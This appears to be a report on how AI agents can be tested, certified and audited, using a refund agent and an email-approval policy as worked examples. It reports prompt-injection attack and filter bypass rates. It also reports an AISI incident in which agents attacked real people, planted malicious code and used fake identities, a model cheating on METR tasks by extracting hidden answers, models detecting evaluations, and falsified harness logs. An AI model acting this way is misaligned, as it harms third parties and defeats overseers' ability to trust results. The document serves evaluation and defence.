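The department relied mainly on complaints, but DLA Piper reports that the city's hotline misrouted 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the department received very few complaints and didn't check whether its intake process was missing any. The lack of complaints was therefore very weak evidence of compliance.

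The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. By November 2026 it had a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement. National Law Review describes Connecticut's new AI law as derived from laws such as New York's, but focused on notices and without a required bias audit. The Connecticut law's rules on hiring tools take effect in October 2027.

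### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and scores all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

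Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The two had agreed on 363 (75.6%), which the team calls substantial. But if each researcher answered yes at about the same rate as in the final scores, kappa would be only about 0.51, almost the same as for the two refund auditors in the earlier example. The team names ambiguous wording as a core source of disagreement, along with differences in how much detail the companies published.

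A vague promise is still vague when it is turned into a yes-or-no question. One commitment was to empower "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. To score it, the researchers had to decide what empowering a team involves, and they required the company to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection met this test. The researchers developed their criteria as they scored and discovered where they disagreed. That is reasonable for a first study, but a certifier that did the same could end up fitting the criteria to the companies.

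A score of zero meant that the researchers had found insufficient public evidence, so it covered both companies that had done nothing and companies that had acted without disclosing it. This ambiguity matters most for the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven companies scored zero here, but they had never promised to publish their security measures, and publishing some details could help a thief. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. Only the lower figure fits the company scores it describes, since eleven were zero and none was above two-thirds.

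Some companies also earned points too easily. Fourteen of the 16 got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but only eight make models that produce either. Most of the others got full marks because they had nothing to label. All 16 got a point for joining a forum for sharing information, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only seven got the next point, for a forum that shares information on risks. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

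Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show it has been met. They also want commitments to fit each company's role, since a company that doesn't develop models has few weights to protect. They suggest a public report after six months. "Not applicable" and "cannot tell" scores would have been useful additions.

### What NIST and OWASP offer

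Zhao reviewed several guidance drafts current in September 2026 that a standard writer might borrow criteria from, including two initial public drafts from NIST. Zhao concludes that such guidance describes what a system should record or enable, without specifying which records would settle a particular claim. The July NIST draft contains the documentation templates mentioned earlier, which have no defined field for an approval step or for the rules that decide whether an agent's action takes effect. A vendor could complete every template without getting a pass or fail result. The August draft is a framework for evaluating AI systems, in which NIST cautions that benchmarks often measure proxies.

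A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, goes further on permissions. Under it, a confirmation in the agent's own interface does not count as authorisation by itself, and an auditor can check whether an agent follows this rule. But the draft leaves the choice of policy and the criteria for compliance to each organisation that deploys an agent, so the standard writer still has the main task of setting those criteria.

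In December 2025, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, a catalogue of risks with advice on reducing them. Nannini and colleagues regard it as useful material for standards developers, though it came too late for the draft European cybersecurity standard they examined. Some of its advice is easy to turn into a check. For example, one entry asks for logs of the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of a message. An auditor can see whether the log has that field, but its presence doesn't show that the agent wrote to the right person. Galdon Clavell and colleagues count at least 74 taxonomies of AI risk and say that almost all of them name risks without showing how to audit them.

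The CatchBench rerun described earlier gives some idea of how hard the next step is. Its rule set combined five rules that cite OWASP guidance, and overall it scored only slightly higher than flagging every agent. It did better than flagging every agent on four of the six sources of test cases and slightly worse on the other two, so a certifier that used it as a pass-or-fail test would sometimes do no better than if it had failed everyone. Other rule sets may do better, but writing a list of risks as code is clearly not enough to make it a usable test.

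### Rules, expert judgement and safety cases

Detailed rules like the finished refund requirement make verdicts predictable and let buyers compare vendors. The best objection is that companies can satisfy them without serving their purpose. An employer can leave the scope of Local Law 144 by giving the tool's score slightly less weight, and a refund agent can meet a per-card limit even if a customer gets around it by using two cards. Defenders of rules can reply that a loophole in a written rule is at least visible. Once someone notices the second card, the standard writer can apply the limit to each customer instead and cap total losses to catch tricks nobody has thought of yet. This works only if someone revises the standard soon enough to keep up with agents, which change quickly.

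Alternatively, a standard could state a broad principle, such as "the agent must not expose the retailer to unreasonable losses", and leave experts to apply it. An expert would object to the second card without waiting for a new edition of the standard. But experts disagree, and vendors can look for a lenient one. Wang and colleagues' two scorers disagreed on 117 of 480 scores, even though they worked on the same project and had divided the commitments into small parts. Supporters of principles would answer that the wording improves with use if certifiers publish their decisions with reasons, because later auditors could follow them as judges follow earlier cases. That seems plausible, but after enough decisions the principle would have become a set of detailed rules, and the first vendors would have been certified before those rules existed.

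A safety case puts the burden on the vendor. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step, and a reviewer tries to find the weak points. Zhao contrasts it with an auditable claim, which a third party checks against records. The vendor of the refund agent might argue as follows:

- The retailer can accept 5,000 euros a year in losses from fraud.
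- Attackers will make about 1,000 attempts a year, for at most 200 euros each.
- In tests, 4% of attempts persuaded the agent to pay.
- The payment provider's fraud filter stops half of these payments.
- Expected losses are therefore at most 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.5 × 200 = 4,000 euros.

A good reviewer would ask where the filter's figure came from. If the provider measured it on stolen cards, it may not apply to genuine customers who lie about a broken kettle. If the filter stops none of them, the expected loss is 8,000 euros and the argument fails. A checklist with separate items for the agent's tests and the filter might have passed both, because each figure was correct for what it measured. The reviewer could also question the 1,000 attempts, since attackers who find a method that works will probably use it more often.

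The main objection to safety cases is that the vendor chooses the argument. Reviewers tend to examine the steps they are given and may not notice that the case never mentions vouchers. Two reviewers can also disagree about whether an argument is convincing, and a retailer can't easily compare two vendors' cases. To address this, a standard can prescribe part of the content. It could fix the top claim and the acceptable loss, require an answer to every entry on the OWASP list, allow the reviewer to run new tests, and require unresolved objections to be published with the certificate. Individual steps, such as the 4%, can be auditable claims with their own decision rules. The reviewer then needs judgement mainly to decide whether the steps support the conclusion and whether anything is missing.

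For most agents, it seems best to combine detailed rules for whatever can be checked against records with a safety case for how the parts work together. How much to spend on the rules and on the safety case depends on the possible harm. An agent that can refund at most 20 euros per customer hardly justifies weeks of expert review, and a short list of rules and a low cap on total payments would serve its vendor better. The certificate should state which conclusions rest on a reviewer's judgement.

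## How an agent's behaviour is tested

The finished refund requirement relies on six months of payment records, which a new agent doesn't have. A laboratory can get evidence earlier by sending the agent invented requests and counting how often it pays when it should refuse. Schemes organise testing differently, and AIUC-1 has its own test programme, but in general the laboratory lists the threats, writes scenarios, runs them many times in a test environment, scores the runs and compares the result with a threshold. If the agent fails, the vendor fixes it and the laboratory retests it.

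### Threats, scenarios and the test environment

The threat list for the refund agent would include customers who lie about a delivery date, split a claim into smaller ones, pose as the store manager or hide instructions in an attached receipt. It would also include failures that involve no attacker, such as misreading an honest customer's order. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends mapping known and unknown risks to find blind spots, and weighing each risk by severity and likelihood. A trick that could empty the retailer's account would then get far more test runs than one that costs 5 euros.

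The laboratory turns each threat into several scenarios, each with an order, the customer's messages and the correct result under refund policy version 7. The scenarios also have to reflect how staff instruct the agent, because vague instructions make some attacks easier. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt injection attacks on agents. In one set of tests, PIGuard, a filter that looks for planted instructions, protected the agent. The attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user had specified the action and all its details, but in 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document asked. If the retailer's employees tell the refund agent to "clear the complaints inbox", the test should include that instruction.

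An agent that refuses every refund would pass a test made up only of attacks, so the laboratory also needs to include valid claims, with a minimum success rate for them. Some defences do make agents worse at legitimate tasks. Ma and colleagues found that DRIFT, which restricts an agent to a plan derived from the user's request, cut the share of ordinary tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%.

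The test environment should contain the whole agent, including its payment tool, approval step and spending limits. The laboratory connects the agent to invented orders and a dummy payment provider, which records payments but moves no money. The laboratory resets everything before each run, or a refund from one run could count towards the 200-euro limit for the same card in the next. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing systems trained by reinforcement learning, resets its simulator for the same reason.

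The laboratory then runs each scenario more than once. A language model's output is usually partly random, so an agent may refuse a false claim nine times and pay it on the tenth.

### What a clean record supports

If an agent fails each run with probability p and the runs are independent, it gets through n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The laboratory can set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

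upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

If an agent completes every test run without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the rate at which such a record would have had a 5% chance of occurring. So 299 runs without a failure support the claim that the rate is below 1%, and 5,000 support the claim that it is below 0.06%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, gives bounds of 13.9% for 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% for 50, so a short demonstration is weak evidence of a low failure rate.

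The refund requirement allows one improper payment per thousand. A laboratory counts runs rather than payments, so the standard needs a separate limit for the test. Suppose this limit is one failed run per thousand, or 0.1%. The table compares an agent that fails 0.5% of runs, five times the limit, with one that fails 0.01%, a tenth of it.

| Clean runs required | 95% upper bound | Chance that the 0.5% agent passes | Chance that the 0.01% agent passes |
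|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 90% | 99.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 22% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 90% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | under 0.01% | 74% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | under 0.01% | 61% |

A test of 299 runs is much too short for this requirement, because the bad agent passes it 22% of the time. Longer tests catch the bad agent but also fail many good ones. An agent that errs once in 10,000 runs would fail the 5,000-run test about 39% of the time.

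The standard can reduce this problem by allowing one failure in 5,000 runs, which gives an upper bound of 0.095%, still below the limit. This raises the good agent's chance of passing from 61% to 91%. Two failures give a bound of 0.126%, which is too high. Two to nine failures are inconclusive, much like Zhao's undecidable verdict, and the laboratory would need more runs. Ten or more would be strong evidence that the agent exceeds the limit.

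A tester can't simply add runs until the result looks good, because that would pass too many bad agents. The standard should state in advance when testing stops. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test for robots that can stop early while keeping the risk of error under control. The test reduced the number of trials by up to 32% without making errors more likely.

These bounds come from the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact probability of each possible number of failures. *CORE-RL* uses it because common approximations become unreliable when the failure rate is close to zero. *AgentAssay* (2026), which covers regression tests for agents, bases a pass on such an interval and proves that this limits the chance of passing an agent that misses the threshold. *Measuring what matters*, the Oxford Internet Institute's review of 445 language model benchmarks, found that only 16% used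 statistical tests in their comparisons.

A reported failure rate of 0% is hard to interpret without the number of runs, and even that number can be misleading. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared zero and near-zero results published by AI developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. In the report on Google's Gemini, the number of attempts ranged from 5 to 30 depending on difficulty. None of these counts can be used directly as n in the formula.

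### Runs that resemble one another

The formula also assumes independent runs, but laboratories often write a small number of attacks and generate many variants of each. An agent that resists "I am the store manager" will probably resist "I manage this store" too. Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview several members of one household. Ghanem and Al-Bander use the statisticians' correction to show how little a panel of similar auditors adds. For test runs, the correction is:

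effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of variants of each attack, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their results, which is 0 if the variants are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. Suppose 5,000 runs consist of 50 variants of each of 100 attacks, and ρ is 0.5. These count as 5,000 / 25.5, or about 196, independent runs. If all 5,000 are clean, the upper bound is about 1.5% instead of 0.06%, and the agent no longer meets the 0.1% limit.

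More variants would hardly help, because 100 attacks with this correlation can never be equivalent to more than 200 independent runs. New attacks help much more. If the laboratory writes 1,000 attacks and uses five variants of each, the total is still 5,000 runs, but they are equivalent to about 1,667 independent runs, and the bound falls to 0.18%.

The laboratory can't estimate ρ when there are no failures to compare, so it has to use results from similar agents or assume a cautious value. *AgentDojo* (2024), one of the benchmarks that AutoDojo extends, contains 629 security cases built on 97 tasks. If the cases were spread evenly over the tasks and ρ were 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 168 independent runs.

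The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs of a cyber security exercise with seven models in July 2026. The runs were neither independent nor alike. In ten of them, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code.

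Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 14.4% (by Wilson's method) if the runs were alike and independent. But this average describes none of the models well. AISI's counts imply that nine of the ten runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives rates of about 21% and 3%. The other five models had no such case in their 44 runs combined.

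The runs also influenced each other. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them, so the interval is probably too narrow. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. It is introducing tighter network controls and monitoring during runs. A laboratory that tests refund agents would need similar measures to keep its runs separate and protect real customers.

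### Deciding which runs failed

For refunds, a program can compare the dummy provider's payments with the policy. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) say in *AutoPI* that agent benchmarks usually use such a program, and that some add an AI judge for criteria a program can't check. The judge might decide whether the agent misled a customer about her rights.

The laboratory has to correct for the scorer's mistakes. A scorer's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good runs that it correctly leaves unflagged. The flagged share contains both real failures and false alarms:

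flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

If an AI judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99% flags 2% of runs, the true failure rate is (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1), or about 1.3%. In 5,000 runs, the judge would flag 100, about 49 of them false alarms. It would also miss about 13 of the 63 real failures.

This estimate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If the specificity were 98.5% instead of 99%, the true rate would be about 0.6%. The laboratory therefore has to measure the judge's accuracy on a large set of runs that people have scored. Even then, a judge with 99% specificity can't show that an agent meets a 0.1% limit, because it would flag about ten of every 1,000 good runs. People can read the flagged runs and remove the false alarms, but they won't see the failures that the judge missed. If the judge's sensitivity is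 80%, 5,000 runs without a confirmed failure support a failure rate below 0.075%, rather than below 0.06%.

Using several AI judges helps less than one might expect. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes. They also want audit reports to include the auditor's false-flag rate if it has been measured.

Sometimes the scorer knows exactly what happened, but it isn't clear how to count it. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested using the same type of agent software. In one task, the model extracted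 hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It chose its standard method before the test, which is an advantage, but the resulting 11.3 hours could be too low because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also discloses that OpenAI had to approve its post and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. It advises against treating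 the evaluation as formal oversight.

The refund agent could cheat by writing its own approval into the test database. A scorer that only checks whether each large payment has an approval would then pass the run. A standard should count such runs as failures and require the laboratory to report them separately, because they reveal a weakness in the approval system as well as in the agent.

### Testing again after a fix

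A vendor whose agent fails will usually change something and ask for a retest. Unlimited retests make it much more likely that an unreliable agent will pass by luck. If a scheme requires 299 runs without a failure, an agent that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. The scheme can require evidence of a real change before each retest, require more runs each time, and state the number of attempts in the test report.

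After a fix, the laboratory should repeat the whole test with new scenarios. If it reran only the failed ones, the vendor could pass by blocking a few phrases, and the laboratory would miss any other attacks that the fix had made easier. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study in which researchers trained a model to resist generated attacks that mostly followed two templates. The success rate of a different family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also report that Anthropic trained a model to recognise instructions planted in the results of tool calls, and that early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text the user had pasted. An update to a certified agent can have similar side effects.

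### Attackers who adapt

The upper bound applies only to requests like those in the test, and real fraudsters can choose others.

Ma and colleagues compared fixed, known attacks with adaptive ones. Starting from the fixed attacks, a language model looked at which had succeeded, suggested reasons and wrote a new attack. It repeated this six times for each target, and all it learned about the agent was how often an attack had worked. On GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but the adaptive attacks succeeded in 28.0% of cases. With another filter, DataFilter, the success rate was 12.6% for fixed attacks and 33.4% for adaptive ones. A certifier that used only the fixed attacks would have found no failures with PIGuard and might have passed the agent.

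GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and others did better. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, adaptive attacks got past PIGuard in only 4.6% of cases. But Damianakis and Psounis's attacks succeeded in more than 70% of AgentDojo scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B, a newer open-weight model. They also cite a study of twelve defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Once the attackers adapted, most of the twelve failed more than 90% of the time.

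A success rate also doesn't measure how many techniques work. Damianakis and Psounis therefore classify attacks into 34 techniques and report the share of techniques that succeeded at least once, which was more than 90% against Qwen3.6-35B. Their best evidence for measuring this share comes from tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model withstood an adaptive attacker with 150 attempts in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use a technique that imitates the structure of a conversation. The unrestricted attacker could have used the same technique, so its search evidently missed many attacks that would have worked.

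The chance of an improper refund also grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 0.06% chance of success, a fraudster who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 45% chance of getting at least one improper refund. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies statistical certificates that limit the probability that an agent completes a multi-step task within a given number of attempts. A refund standard could set its limit in the same form, for example "at most a 5% chance of an improper refund in 1,000 attempts".

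Results also depend on what the attacker knows. Damianakis and Psounis gave their attacker the user's task and let it try repeatedly. They warn that their figures favour the attacker and do not estimate the risk in ordinary use. Such a test seems right for certification, where discovering a weakness that few fraudsters would find is usually better than missing a more obvious one.

Progent and ROPE, two defences that restrict an agent's actions instead of searching for suspicious text, kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every type of task in the AgentDojo tests. Such rates would still be too high for the refund agent, but the certifier can check the payment service's refund limit, which provides evidence that doesn't depend on any list of attacks.

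### Leaked tests and agents that detect them

A test becomes less informative once the vendor has seen it or it has appeared in a model's training data. The Oxford Internet Institute found that 38% of the benchmarks it reviewed reused material from existing benchmarks or exams. Reuse makes leaks more likely, but this figure doesn't measure how much leaks raised scores. A laboratory can look for a leak by comparing an agent's results on published scenarios with its results on new ones of similar difficulty. If the refund agent fails none of 1,000 published scenarios but 12 of 1,000 new ones, the laboratory should base its verdict on the new ones.

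Even with secret scenarios, a model may detect that it is being tested. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, describes a safety report that Meta published in April 2026 on its model Muse Spark. The model said it suspected an evaluation in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks, compared with 2.0% in Meta's internal evaluations. The difference suggests that some tests are much easier to recognise than others. However, this account is second-hand, and a stated suspicion doesn't prove that the model behaved differently. A model may also suspect a test without saying so. METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment.

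An agent that detects a test could bias the result in either direction. It might be more careful during the test and then pay improper refunds in the shop. It might also take more risks because it treats the people in the test as fictional, which would make the laboratory's figure too high. AISI hasn't been able to establish how far its agents believed they were in a fictional scenario when they targeted real people.

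The certifier could use mystery shoppers, who place real orders and later make false claims through the retailer's website, so the agent would see nothing unusual. This is slow and expensive, and 300 purchases without an improper refund would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. But if mystery shoppers obtained improper refunds far more often than testers did in the laboratory, the certifier would know that the laboratory result was unreliable.

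### When the shop differs from the laboratory

A realistic, secret test can still produce the wrong result if customers send a different mix of requests from the one tested. Suppose the agent gives in to 2% of attacks and mishandles 0.02% of honest requests. If 1% of all requests are attacks, it fails on about 0.04% of requests, which is within the 0.1% limit. If a trick spreads on social media and attacks rise to 10%, the same agent fails on about 0.22%. The laboratory should report the two rates separately so that each retailer can combine them with its own estimate of fraud.

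NIST distinguishes three levels of testing. Model testing uses a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people try to get past an application's safeguards. Field testing examines the system in use. Running the refund agent for a few weeks with real customers and a low cap on payments would show which requests the laboratory had overlooked.

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, August 2026) sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design tests around their own goals. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework explicitly covers agents. Each test uses what NIST calls Events and Tools to produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For instance, a retailer that wants to measure improper payments might use a day of attempted fraud as an Event. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments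 on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with one-size-fits-all tests. NIST accepted comments until 6 October 2026, so the final version may differ.

Tailored tests should reduce the difference between how an agent behaves in testing and in the shop, because a retailer can use its own policy and typical customer messages. They are less suitable for comparing vendors. If one vendor's test concentrates on fraud and another's on honest mistakes, their failure rates measure different things. A certification scheme could use NIST's method to write a common set of scenarios, which every agent must pass, and let each retailer add its own. NIST has also drafted guidance on automated benchmarks. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, acknowledges that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations are only beginning to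 emerge.

Zhao proposed to NIST that evaluation records name exactly what the evaluator tested. A retailer that had installed version 3.3 of the refund agent could then see from the report that the laboratory had tested version 3.2. Zhao also asked for the version of the test software, a comparison with a trivial baseline for each source of test cases, and a rerun with fixed software versions.

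## Which records can prove what an agent did

A laboratory may find that version 3.2 of the refund agent made no improper payments in 5,000 test runs. That doesn't establish that the agent made none last March, when it served real customers and may have run with a changed setting. To verify a claim about past actions, an auditor who didn't observe them needs records and a reason to trust those records.

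The agent's results are not enough to prove what it did either. Liu, Guo and colleagues point out in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* that an agent can return a correct, harmless answer after using resources it had no permission to use. The refund agent could pay the right amount after searching other customers' orders, and an auditor who saw only the payment would miss the search.

### A month of emails

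Zhao describes a firm that says "a person approves every external email" and examines that claim under five states of the evidence. Zhao constructed the records for teaching and ran no agent. The narrowed claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve a permission, called a grant, on the firm's authorisation server before the agent sends the email. The grant names the recipient and includes a hash of the attachment, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does.

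Three separate systems keep records. The agent logs its own actions, the authorisation server logs grants, and the mail gateway logs deliveries. Every external email must pass through the gateway.

In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which doesn't record what the agent sent in March, so the auditor can't determine whether the claim is true.

In state B, the auditor has all three records for one email, and they are consistent. The server logged a user's approval at 10:02:11, and four seconds later the gateway logged a delivery to the approved recipient with a matching attachment. This email met the policy, but the claim about March still lacks support because the auditor hasn't matched the other deliveries to approvals.

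In State C, the agent emailed the document to a press address after a click on "confirm". The server's log contains no grant for this email, so the email contradicts the claim if the log is complete for the period in which someone could have issued one. The click doesn't count because P-7 requires a grant, and only the agent's own interface recorded the click. The verdict doesn't rule out that the user wanted to send the document, and they may well have.

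State D also has no surviving record of a grant for the email, but the verdict is undecidable, as it was when the refund agent's approval log was lost. The firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage, and that log may have contained the grant.

In state E, the agent's log is signed and passes every integrity check. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no grant for the fourth email, but P-7 applies here only to emails that the agent sent. The verdict is undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected to it, identifies the sender.

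### Why one breach is enough

The press email alone contradicts the claim about March, even if every other email had a grant. Zhao's proof assumes that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its log but never records one that it didn't take. It also assumes that independent systems accurately record whatever passes through them and that the audited party can't alter their records. If the records show an email and a complete log of grants has none that covers it, then the agent sent that email without a grant in every history that could have produced these records. The claim is therefore false, and further records can't change that.

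To support the claim, the auditor must rule out every breach, including unrecorded ones. A thousand emails sent with grants don't rule out another sent without a grant. Zhao derives three conditions from this, each by comparing two possible histories that leave the same records, as with the lost approval log.

The first condition is coverage. The auditor needs evidence that would reveal any unrecorded breach, usually a record that the audited party doesn't write. Suppose the auditor has only the agent's log, and every entry in it conforms. The log would be identical if the agent had also sent an email without a grant and that email had gone unlogged. The claim would then be false, so the auditor can't report that it is supported. The gateway's log, however, would contain the extra email.

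The second condition concerns authorisation. Where a policy requires a person to approve an action, independent records must show that the person approved the details that determine its effect, here the recipient and the attachment. If the server recorded only that a user approved "an email" at 10:02, the record would be the same whether the user had approved sending a contract to the firm's outside lawyer or something else entirely. An approval recorded only by the agent is no better, since the agent could have made the entry without a person's approval. The refund requirement meets this condition by asking for approval of a particular order and amount, recorded in a log that the agent can't write to.

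The third condition is completeness, which vendors can easily confuse with integrity. A log is complete if every relevant event has an entry, and it has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since they were written. Vendors often protect integrity with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one. Altering an old entry breaks the links after it, although the log's owner can rebuild the whole chain unless an outsider holds a copy of an earlier hash. But if the agent never logs an email, the chain is still intact and the signatures are still valid, so neither can establish that the log is complete.

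Meeting all three conditions doesn't guarantee support. If the agent could also send mail through a private account, the gateway's log would be complete for the gateway's own traffic but would miss anything sent from that account. Similarly, the payment provider's export covers every refund that provider made, but not money the agent sent through another provider.

The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is generous. It matters little for the press email, because the gateway confirms delivery and a firm has no obvious reason to invent evidence against itself. But a log can also contain a made-up test result or a sentence that the model never wrote.

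### Hash chains on false logs

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain detects such falsehoods. They studied harnesses, the programs that pass messages between a model and its tools and usually also write the log. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding tool, and made aider falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified on all 28 logs, as it had to, because the logs were already false when aider computed the hashes. The experiment therefore demonstrates a known property of hash chains.

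An outside log revealed all 28 falsehoods. A separate process, which the harness didn't control, recorded every request to the model and every reply, along with the programs the harness started and the files it changed. Dai and colleagues then mechanically compared this log with the harness's own. Entries found only in the outside log were omissions, and entries found only in the harness's log were fabrications or rewrites.

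They call this their easiest test because they knew in advance what was false. For the harder tests, they altered one item in each of many logs and gave the program one log at a time, as an auditor would receive it.

| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered logs flagged in error |
|---|---|---|
| aider made to write falsely | 28 of 28 | not measured |
| Unseen logs in five formats | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exceptions named beforehand; 1 of 115 with exceptions added later |
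| Logs from another vendor's model, with all rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The exceptions cover text that a harness may legitimately write itself. In the second test, the researchers added some of these exceptions after reading the logs, so the single false alarm probably makes the method look better than it was. The last test is the most convincing because the researchers couldn't adjust the rules to the results.

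The comparison also found gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness that the researchers ran as released, omitted tool calls from its logs in 19 of 28 runs with that third vendor's model. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call at a time, so when the model sent several at once, it rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. The resulting log contains nothing false and has no visible gap, so a vendor can hand it over in good faith without knowing it is incomplete. Among 365 unaltered logs, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

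Careful reading would be a poor substitute for the comparison. When AI models read the altered and unaltered logs separately, one flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the unaltered ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the unaltered ones. People did worse, with a majority of three readers flagging 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the unaltered ones. These readers were volunteers from the researchers' own circle, so professional auditors might do better. All three models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence came from sources other than the agent's own words.

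An outside log has weaknesses too. An AI attacker that knew the comparison rules got fabrications past them in all 35 attempts by repeating a genuine sentence from the same log. After a one-line correction, all 50 attempts in a second round failed. The method also requires trusting whoever runs the outside log, because they could rewrite it. To check their own log, the researchers compared 708 calls with the model provider's copies, and all of them matched.

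A harness can give false results to the model as well as the auditor. In 14 runs, the researchers changed any failing software test output to a pass before it reached the model or the harness's log. The outside record of the model's messages therefore contained the same false passes. But the outside log also captured the failure code that the test program returned, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. For the refund agent, the equivalent of this code is the payment provider's own record of each payment. A copy of the messages reporting to the agent that a payment had succeeded would be weaker evidence.

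The experiments covered five harnesses and 14 coding tasks, each of which took seven minutes or less. An agent that works for days across several companies' systems would be harder to record, because no single process would have access to everything it did.

### What agent software records today

Dai and colleagues also had an AI model examine 16 agent frameworks and quote the source code for each verdict. It found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself, and a model from a second vendor also found none. Three of the frameworks kept a log to which the software could only add entries, but an outsider would still have to trust the software that wrote the log.

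Checking and recording each tool call seems to slow an agent very little. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group as Zhao's, measures Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis also records each call's full arguments, so an auditor could read the amount of every refund it let through. It can't record calls that bypass it, and it records who made a call more reliably than who originally delegated the task.

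Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field that is missing from every relevant log entry, the policy is undecidable, however long the log is. For example, if an approval system records only that somebody approved a refund, an auditor can't later determine what amount that person saw. It is therefore best to write the requirement before designing the log.

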